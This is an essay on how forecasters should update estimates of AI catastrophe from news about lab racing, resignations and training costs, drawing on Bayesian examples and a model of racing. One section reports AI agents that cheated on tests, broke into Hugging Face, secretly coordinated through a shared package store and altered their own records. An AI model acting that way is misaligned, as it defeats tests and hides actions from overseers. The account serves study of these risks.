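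They also found that share prices hardly responded when the Fed unexpectedly did nothing, presumably because investors thought it had only postponed a change. A quiet month at the labs might likewise mean only that a release has been delayed. But timing matters more for AI if it could arrive before the safeguards do. A shareholder loses little when a rate cut comes a few weeks late, whereas a series of AI releases that each come slightly early can add up to less time to prepare those safeguards.

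Speed also matters when an estimate has an end date, as Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 did. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe at 20%, with half of that risk falling before 2040. If faster progress convinces her that three-quarters of it falls before 2040, her estimate of the risk before 2040 rises from 10% to 15%, but her overall estimate stays at 20%. Two people who compare their reactions to the same news need to check that their estimates cover the same period.

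A fast pace of releases is also weaker evidence of racing than it looks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, by the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), lists major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with six release dates in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A forecaster who had expected the pace of 2024 to continue would have underestimated the 2025 count by a factor of more than two. But a count of releases can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of more money or better methods, and only the first is racing. She may hardly need to know the cause of the speed to estimate how much time is left, but she does need to know it to judge how hard the labs are racing.

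### Improbable details

Every real event has details that nobody predicted, and these can make it feel like a large surprise even to someone who foresaw its outline. But a surprising detail, meaning one that had a low probability, is relevant to a hypothesis only if its likelihood ratio is far from 1. A detail that had one chance in 1,000 of occurring whether or not AI leads to catastrophe is very surprising but irrelevant to whether a catastrophe will happen.

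Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, built a theory of visual attention on this distinction, though they use the word "surprise" differently, for the change that an observation makes to someone's beliefs. They measure it by comparing posterior with prior for each hypothesis h:

S = Σ P(h|E) × log₂[P(h|E)/P(h)]

A doubling of a single hypothesis's probability counts as one "wow", so extreme racing would give the first forecaster 0.17 wows and typical racing almost none. Itti and Baldi point out that an observation can be very improbable under both a hypothesis and its only rival, and then it provides very little evidence about which is right. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses the example of television static, called the "snow-screen paradox". Any particular pattern of dots is extremely improbable, but once the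 viewer has realised that the screen is showing static, she learns nothing from the next pattern.

Itti and Baldi tested their theory on eight people who watched video clips while a camera tracked their eyes. Their measure of surprise predicted where people looked nearly 20% better than the next-best measure, which picked out whatever was merely unusual. The experiment didn't test whether people read the news as efficiently.

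Some striking details of the AI race have no obvious relevance. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released the first version of Claude. If two labs each picked a working day at random from the same year, they would match about once in 250 tries. The coincidence is less remarkable when other releases are counted, because Andrews and Farboodi's list contains 31 releases by four labs. If the labs had picked their dates at random within each year, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that two labs would match somewhere on the list.

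One lab may have timed its launch to match the other's, which would be evidence of racing. But someone already 95% sure of racing has little left to learn about whether it is happening. Even if the shared date made her certain, her estimate would rise by only the 1.1 points she gains from confirmation of direction, unless the date was also evidence of how hard the labs were racing.

By comparison, suppose a lab releases a model after its own safety team has reported that the model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The forecaster gives this a 6% chance if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 2% chance if it isn't, or about 3.4% overall. That makes it less surprising than a one-in-250 coincidence, but its likelihood ratio of 3 would raise her estimate from 35.9% to about 63%. This increase depends entirely on her reasons for choosing 6% and 2%, so someone who disputes her conclusion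 should dispute those reasons.

Many details fall somewhere between these two. Carlsmith (2023), in *predictable updating about ai risk*, recalls that people had worried for years about "race dynamics" before Google went into a "Code Red" over AI and Microsoft's chief executive announced that "the race starts today". Few of them can have predicted those words. Google could have picked a label other than "Code Red" without changing anything it did. An open declaration of a race might be relevant, if companies that boast of racing find it harder to slow down together later. A forecaster who thinks so has to judge how much more likely such declarations are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. She should also count the developments that Carlsmith says made some of the worriers more optimistic, such as the public's unexpected sympathy for worries about AI.

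A detail can reverse the meaning of the main event. In May and August 1994 the Fed raised its rate by 50 basis points each time, when investors had expected about 37 and 36. An unexpectedly large rise normally pushes up longer-term yields, but according to Kuttner they fell both times because the Fed's announcements suggested that it would not raise rates again soon. Similarly, a lab might rush out a model and on the same day sign an enforceable agreement with its rivals to pause, and the agreement could matter more than the release.

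### No price for lab conduct

Kuttner could work out what investors had expected because there was a contract whose value depended on the Fed's decision. No comparable contract pays out according to how hard AI labs race. Writing one would be difficult, since there is no agreed unit for haste or lost caution, and nobody outside a lab can observe how it would have behaved without competitors. The Fed's decision is also a single number, which since 1994 it has announced on the day, usually after a scheduled meeting, whereas information about labs' conduct comes out gradually through launches, leaks and resignations.

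The nearest substitute is to watch other prices when AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi examined yields on US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Investors evidently learned something from the releases, but it is hard to tell what. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains why. People have less reason to save for the future whether they expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, so either expectation should raise interest rates.

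Falling yields could therefore mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction or less hopeful of abundance. In a simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, which could be either a disaster or a world without scarcity. The same figures would also fit slower expected growth in consumption. Other economists have proposed explanations in which growth expectations rise, for instance that AI enriches people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. A forecaster could not be sure from these prices whether investors thought catastrophe had become more or less likely.

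Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases using Metaculus, a site where people forecast when someone will first build a general AI system that meets a set list of criteria. They counted a release as good news about the rate of progress if the median predicted date moved closer in the weeks around it, and as bad news if the date moved further away. The fall in yields was statistically significant around the 17 good-news releases but not around the 13 bad-news ones. This method resembles Kuttner's use of futures, with the change in a forecast standing in for the surprise. But Metaculus is not a betting market, and Andrews and Farboodi expect its forecasts to adjust more slowly than prices do. The Metaculus question is also about the speed of progress, so forecasts on it would not show whether the labs had become less careful.

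The timing is also less precise for model releases. Kuttner could compare one day's price with the next. Andrews and Farboodi used windows of up to 30 trading days on either side of a release, because outside experts sometimes try a new model early and yields appear to start moving in advance. Such long windows include plenty of other news. Even with one-day windows, Bernanke and Kuttner found that surprise rate cuts had almost no effect on shares when they came on the same day as employment figures, apparently because the bad news about jobs offset the good news about rates. A model release can likewise combine bad and good news if it shows that a lab hurried and that its safety methods have improved.

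We can therefore learn what a forecaster expected only from what she said or wrote at the time, and a prediction that "labs will race" leaves out most of the information this calculation requires. A forecaster who wrote only that could later call either typical or extreme racing expected, even though, with the numbers used here, the probability she should end up with differs by 25 points between the two.

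## How much should one dramatic event at a lab change?

News about AI labs often comes as a single dramatic event, such as a break-in or a resignation. In a January 2024 essay, "Against Learning From Dramatic Events", the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people change their minds too much after such events. He wrote that someone who already has a sensible estimate of how often they happen should barely change her views when one does.

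His main example is the dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines a person who, before the pandemic, thought two theories equally likely. In one, the chance of a pandemic caused by a lab leak is 33% per decade, and in the other it is 10%. She therefore put the chance of such a pandemic in the next decade at about 21%.

If a leak then causes a pandemic, her probability for the first theory rises from 50% to just over 76%, because such a leak was 3.3 times as probable under the first theory as under the second. Her estimate for the following decade rises to about 27.5%. If the decade passes without such a pandemic, her probability for the first theory falls to about 43% and her estimate for the following decade to about 20%.

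Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a risk of 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%, so the policy should not depend on how COVID began. He reasons the same way about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who had studied the record of terrorism could have predicted that an enormous attack would happen about once every 50 years and decided in advance how much to spend on preventing it. When the attack came, she would have had little reason to change that amount.

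### The exceptions

Alexander allows several exceptions. Some events would be so improbable given what a person currently believes that a single one should change those beliefs a great deal. His example is learning that King Charles is a lizard alien. An event can also reveal a flaw in the model behind a forecast, such as when an organisation nobody had counted as a terrorist threat turns out to be planning attacks. A single event can also matter a lot when the question is how one particular thing works. For example, a person whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity should expect it to happen again.

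A lab's broken promise is like the spouse's infidelity if the lab broke it the first time that keeping it required a sacrifice. Suppose a forecaster thinks a lab is equally likely to be reliable, keeping 90% of the promises that require a sacrifice, or unreliable, keeping 20% of them. She gives the lab a 55% chance of keeping its next such promise. If the lab breaks it, she should be 89% sure that the lab is unreliable and give it only a 28% chance of keeping the one after that.

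Another forecaster might have watched companies make 25 such promises and break 20 of them. One more broken promise raises the rate from 80% to 81%, so he learns almost nothing about companies in general. He may still learn something about this company if he had thought it was an exception. How much someone should have learned when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause therefore depends on what they had believed beforehand about pledges and about Anthropic.

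### Objections from Alexander's readers

The best replies to the essay accept its arithmetic but question its assumptions. One reader kept the theorem but changed the two theories. In this reader's example, the chance of a leak is 90% per decade under one theory and 10% under the other, and a forecaster thinks the second theory is nine times as likely. Her estimate of the chance of a leak starts at 18%, close to Alexander's, but a single leak makes the theories equally likely and raises her estimate to 50%. Alexander's update was small because leaks were fairly uncommon under both of his theories. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much her theories differ, as well as the average they produce.

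Others objected that the rate of such events can change. School shootings may inspire imitators, and Australia tightened its gun laws after the Port Arthur massacre of 1996. In these cases, the event changes the chance of another as well as being evidence about it. The same can happen at AI labs. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after their models broke out of testing environments, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests in the summer of 2026 to add monitoring and safeguards. If the safeguards work, another breakout should become less likely.

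Many readers said they had never thought about lab leaks before 2020. Alexander had called people stupid for reacting only after a disaster, but nobody can research every danger in advance. A person with no settled estimate has good reason to change her view a lot when she first forms one. Someone who claims to have expected the event cannot use this defence.

Another reply is that some events show how much has gone unseen. For example, a shop manager's daily stock check finds about $200 of goods missing, and he assumes that is the amount stolen. Then he learns that a thief took $500 worth of goods that the check had missed. The theft is small, but he can no longer trust the $200 figure, and the true losses could be many times larger.

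### When ten scandals are one piece of evidence

Scandals that share a cause are easy to double count, as are predictions that all amount to "the labs will race". Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a lab's safety culture is broken, and thinks any given scandal is twice as likely if it is. Ten unrelated scandals would double her odds ten times, raising her estimate to 99.6%. But if the first scandal was a botched launch that would have led to the other nine whatever the culture was like, her odds double only once, and her estimate rises to 33%.

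Most real cases lie between these extremes. To combine two events, she multiplies the likelihood ratio of the first by the likelihood ratio of the second *given that the first has already happened*. Suppose a break-in is three times as likely if the culture is broken as if it is sound, so that a break-in raises her estimate from 20% to 43%. A safety researcher then resigns and cites the break-in. On its own, a resignation might have a likelihood ratio of 2. But she thinks that after a break-in, a resignation has a 60% chance if the culture is broken and a 50% chance if it is sound, a ratio of only 1.2. Her estimate should rise to 47%. If she treated the two events as unrelated, she would reach 60%.

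David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 fits this pattern. He cited the company's break-in at Hugging Face when explaining why he left, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Resignations can also share a cause. When many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, their former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them, but suspected they shared his belief that the company was close to human-level AI and unready for it. If so, their exits are good evidence that several well-placed people held that view, but weaker evidence that it is right, because the researchers had worked in the same place and could have influenced one another.

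Public tallies of incidents can make the problem worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that logged one researcher's resignation as an AI "hazard", as OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) shows. A forecaster who measures danger by the length of such a list will count a break-in twice if somebody resigns over it.

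### Which events reach the news

News organisations report a resignation but not the thousands of employees who came to work as usual. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* argues that ten stories of bad behaviour are good evidence about a village of 100 people but almost no evidence about a world of 10 billion, where somebody will do nearly anything. The stories may all be accurate and still describe only the most extreme behaviour.

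The leading labs are few enough to resemble the village, but they employ thousands of people. Suppose 5,000 researchers work at them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publicly resigning over safety in a given year if the labs are careful, or 4 in 1,000 if the labs are reckless. That means about five such resignations a year are expected from careful labs and 20 from reckless ones. The chance of at least one is over 99% either way, so the news that somebody has resigned has a likelihood ratio very close to 1.

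A forecaster learns much more by counting resignations once a year than by reacting to each one. In this example, 15 in a year would favour recklessness by about 330 to 1, and six would favour carefulness by about 800 to 1. Those ratios assume that people decide independently. In practice, a team may leave together after its leader goes, so the true ratios would be far less extreme, though the yearly count would still be more informative.

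### Small updates for quiet periods

Single events can still teach us something. Alexander's later essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses people who had warned that sending new weapons to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. The West sent several kinds of weapon, Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and some commentators declared the warnings refuted.

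Alexander again compares two theories, one in which each new kind of weapon brings a 2% chance of a nuclear response and one in which it brings none. For someone who starts with even odds, three uneventful escalations lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%. The drop is small because, under that theory, there was already a 94% chance (0.98 cubed) that all three would pass without a nuclear response.

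She should still make that update of a point and a half, and such updates accumulate. After 50 quiet steps, her probability for the first theory would be about 27%. A more confident warning would lose credibility much faster. Alexander imagines that he thinks the chance of an election ending in dictatorship is negligible, a friend puts it at 90%, and he averages the two to get 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, the combined estimate should be 0.09%.

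He adds that if a patient takes ever larger doses of an untested drug, surviving 100 milligrams and then 250 does not show that 1,000 is safe, because the danger grows with the dose. A forecaster who expects each generation of AI models to be more dangerous than the last can likewise take only limited comfort from the generations that caused no disaster. But she should raise her estimate after a bad year only if she would have lowered it after a quiet one.

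### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion by AI agents, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. The agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws. To pass a test, an agent had to break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

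*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that some of the tests were impossible by mistake, and that agents stuck on these had looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

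Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any test, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting it the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

An informed forecaster already knew that agents sometimes cheat on tests. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent editing a test or looking up an answer. If she had assumed that the agents acted independently and that each had a 1% chance of attacking another company, she would have expected about 12 attackers among 1,200. Seven hundred attackers cannot be reconciled with that assumption, whatever her estimate of catastrophe. This is Alexander's exception for an event that reveals a flaw in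 the forecaster's model. Because the 700 agents were copies of a few AI models reading the same messages, they are not 700 separate pieces of evidence. They show that once agents can communicate, one bad idea can spread to most of them.

Cotra knew about the break-in before the investigation started, but wrote afterwards that she had still been wrong about five things. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. She had not expected them to risk failing their own tests to help the group, or to work so hard at altering their own records. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. One commenter proposed a less alarming interpretation, in which the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks and found that communication and concealment helped. Both interpretations fit what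 the agents did, so it may not be possible to tell from the transcripts how much more worried a forecaster should be. But under either interpretation, it is more likely that future agents will do the same.

The altered records matter, like the undetected theft from the shop, because quiet periods are weaker evidence of safety if agents can hide what they do. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent disguised one command as another at least once, though only on a small scale. If observers would notice only half of all serious incidents, three quiet steps in a calculation like the one about Ukraine would lower a probability of 50% to 49.2% instead of 48.5%.

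Huamani notes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from tests and gained access to real computer systems. Alexander wrote that he would update if an unlikely event happened twice in a row, but these two events may not be independent. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask, among other things, whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs. If both labs had trained their models in a way that rewards cheating, the second escape would add little evidence that models cheat, but it would show that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

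The break-in is much weaker evidence about racing. A lab without competitors could also have set impossible tests and failed to isolate its agents. To connect the incident to the race, a forecaster would need to know whether OpenAI had skipped precautions to save time. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, not the company's decisions.

### Two resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

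People who followed the field had heard similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts this one as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement about safety from the leading labs since 2023. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that Axios journalists had spoken with dozens of people inside the companies who had sounded increasingly frightened for months. A forecaster who knew all this would have been almost certain that another frightened researcher would speak out.

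A forecaster could still learn from the details of Coxon's resignation. Critics had accused the labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had no money to gain from hype, which makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere but thinks that many lab employees have lost touch with the outside world, which distorts their forecasts. Lambert considers human extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. The resignation prompted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, to say that he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. His estimate was arguably more informative than the resignation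 itself, because a forecaster could compare it with what she had assumed people in his position believed.

Robinson then resigned in October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, and he argued in The Atlantic that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

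Robinson's departure was no more surprising than Coxon's. The Next Web had already reported that OpenAI had dissolved a series of safety teams since 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) had listed four more departures by people in safety, ethics and related roles. But Robinson described his own work, so his account is evidence about how much care the launches received. It is therefore also evidence about the degree of racing, which a forecaster may not have foreseen. The forecaster should discount his account somewhat because employees who thought the launches were careful had less reason to write essays about them.

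### What public attention changes

Alexander ends his essay by explaining why dramatic events matter even when they teach insiders little. Many people in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse there long before the accusations against Harvey Weinstein in 2017, but they weren't confident that others would join them if they acted. The scandal created a moment when each person could expect the others to act, so a campaign that would have failed a year earlier succeeded.

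Coxon's resignation had this kind of effect. Within days it had brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and argues that events such as the break-in at Hugging Face had dried the ground by September. Lichtenberg adds that the public had already turned against data centres.

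The size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. A forecaster would be mistaking attention for evidence if she were more alarmed by Coxon than she was by Leike because 16 times as many people saw Coxon's post.

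Attention can still affect what happens next, and an informed forecaster should allow for that. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reported that Coxon himself hoped the Hugging Face incident would make the labs more willing to cooperate on slowing down. The forecaster who was 95% sure of a race had an estimate of 38.75% (40% with a race, 15% without). If the public reaction convinces her that the chance of restraint has risen from 5% to 10%, her estimate falls to 37.5%. The resignation that frightened millions of people would then have left her slightly less worried, unless she had already assumed that some event of this kind would eventually prompt such a reaction.

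## What had forecasters put on record about how labs would behave?

People who have seen an outcome often misremember what they expected. The best check is an advance record, meaning a dated statement, number or bet made before the event. The race among AI companies became public between December 2022 and February 2023, when Google went into its "Code Red" and Microsoft's chief executive said the race was starting. Only statements from before then can show that somebody foresaw the race itself, but later ones can show how hard and how fast people expected the labs to race.

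### A race on paper

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote about AI arms races, then developed a mathematical model of one with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

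A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

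εse/μ = ε/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the latter case, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between it and the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

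| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes a disaster more likely. More teams usually do too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that condition, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now publish test scores when they release a model, and rivals can try the model themselves. A reader of the paper could have expected that change to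 make the race more dangerous.

However, the model doesn't predict that real labs will race. If μ is 2 instead of 1, so that capability counts for more, two ignorant teams at full enmity take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues gave no dates or odds, and did not estimate μ or e for any actual company. A reader who concluded that labs were 95% likely to race had to make those judgements herself. Bostrom presented the model again, also as a hypothetical, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which many more people read.

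Within a few years, people inside the industry were describing competition as a fact or a near prospect. GoodAI's *AVOIDING THE PRECIPICE* (2017), a blog post by an AI company, called the extreme competition "real" and said it was already affecting where researchers worked. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The Charter is an unusually good advance record because it comes from a company that went on to race and describes both the competition and its possible effect on safety.

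Theorists went on to study when a race would be dangerous. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety save money and work faster than careful ones. The model covers both short and long races but does not forecast which will happen. It also places the risk only on the careless developer, whereas the catastrophes that worry most people in this debate would affect everyone.

There was also a respectable argument for expecting restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that standard investment theory implies competitors should wait when outcomes are very uncertain and losses are severe, and that many people believe a large enough potential disaster would hold a race back. In the paper's own model, however, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The paper appeared three years after the race became public, so it can't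 show what anyone expected in 2022.

The labs did race, and some of their own staff described it that way. Nolan (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI after four years, called the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "very risky gamble". The early writers correctly expected the labs to race, but none seems to have published a probability. Someone who had read them might have given racing an 80% chance, or a 95% chance if she gave little weight to the argument for restraint. By the figures used earlier, confirmation would raise an 80% estimate by 5 percentage points and a 95% estimate by 1.25.

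### How much care the labs gave up

In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In February 2023, when the race was already public, OpenAI still cited this clause as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

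In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave to safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but sometimes had less than a week for newer models.

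Reports that testing had also become less thorough make it less convincing that tests were shorter because testers had found quicker methods. In the three-degree example used earlier, typical racing meant cutting some tests short, and extreme racing meant skipping tests that a lab's own staff considered essential. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI had at least reached the typical degree. Some of its researchers also described something close to the extreme degree. According to City AM, they said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon, though such testing had once been central to its safety strategy.

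In the same month, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version. That version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

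The clause is consistent with the Charter, which promised help only to a careful rival close to success. But it resembles the process that Armstrong and colleagues had described 12 years earlier, in which each team repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others. Someone who knew their model had good reason to expect labs to start tying their precautions to those of their rivals, but could not have predicted from it that OpenAI would put this in writing, or how far any lab would go.

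No one seems to have recorded in advance how far they thought safety testing would shrink. In 2022, a forecaster could have given a probability that the leading lab would have under a month to test its main model by 2025. Neither Metaculus nor Manifold, a site where people trade on the answers to questions, seems to have hosted a well-used question of this kind. Pledges are easier to forecast because companies such as Anthropic publish them, and outsiders can see when the wording changes.

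Part of the difficulty is that outsiders see little of what labs do. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even on the inside, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. Forecasters have also not been asking the most useful questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, to devise questions whose answers would reveal more about the danger from AI. It found that popular questions on forecasting sites were far less informative than its own.

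### The price of a training run

Numerical forecasts are much easier to find for money, although spending, like the number of releases, is better evidence of speed than of racing.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. One cloud provider estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year, had cost over $4.6 million, so she was predicting roughly a 200-fold increase in five years. In August 2022, after technology shares fell, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

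The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October of that year. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier questions, and 89 experts on AI and other threats. One question asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median answer was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, as Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Each superforecaster also gave a figure that they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and the median of these was $70 million.

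The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give a cost of about $400 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Date in question | Forecast | Estimated outcome |
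|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million |
| Superforecasters (median) | October 2022 | End of 2024 | $35 million | $400 million |
| Tournament experts (median) | October 2022 | End of 2024 | $60 million | $400 million |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | August 2023 | 2024 | Over $1 billion | $400 million |
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | 2025 | Perhaps $10 billion | $490 million |

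The superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of 11, and Cotra's was too high by a factor of two. Amodei's forecasts, which Fortune (2024) reported, were further off, at least for single training runs. He spoke of the cost of models, but the estimates in the last column leave out the experiments before a final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Most of that money was therefore not spent on training GPT-4.5.

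The superforecasters were wrong about the present as well as the future. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, later said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. OpenAI tested the model for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so it had probably finished the training before the tournament closed. If so, the forecasters were predicting that nobody would spend that much by the end of 2024, when OpenAI had already done so in secret. Their question covered unreleased models, but Hadshar found no sign in their comments that they had allowed for one.

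Forecasters who predicted low spending argued that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that labs would run short of text to train on. One team suggested that researchers had been showing off with their recent spending. Hadshar quotes other forecasters who expected more spending because rich companies were competing strongly to develop and sell AI. So some forecasters in the tournament did make the racing argument, but it had little effect on the median forecast.

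The superforecasters also expected slow growth afterwards. Their answers implied that spending on the largest run would rise by 6% to 11% a year until 2050. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, whose figures run to July 2026, reports that the cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. At 11% a year, a tenfold rise would have taken 22 years.

Forecasters did better once the race was under way. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years* (2023) opened in June 2023. For the first date settled, the median forecast was $128 million and the result was $178 million, which was inside the middle half of the forecasts. Only 17 people had answered. The result is lower than Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5, but cost estimates depend heavily on the method as well as the date. Some spread the price of the chips over their working life, and others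 use what a cloud company would charge to rent them.

Not everyone had underestimated the labs before 2023, either. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), a question from January 2021, was about computing power instead of money. For the one date with a published result, the median forecast of the 43 people who answered was about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, slightly above the outcome of 13,500.

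Recent forecasts of a billion-dollar training run vary in quality. Epoch AI extended the trend in costs and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The Manifold market *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* showed a 55% chance of such a run by the end of 2026, but apparently nobody had traded on it, so the number is not evidence of what anyone expected.

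### Faster tests, slower scenario

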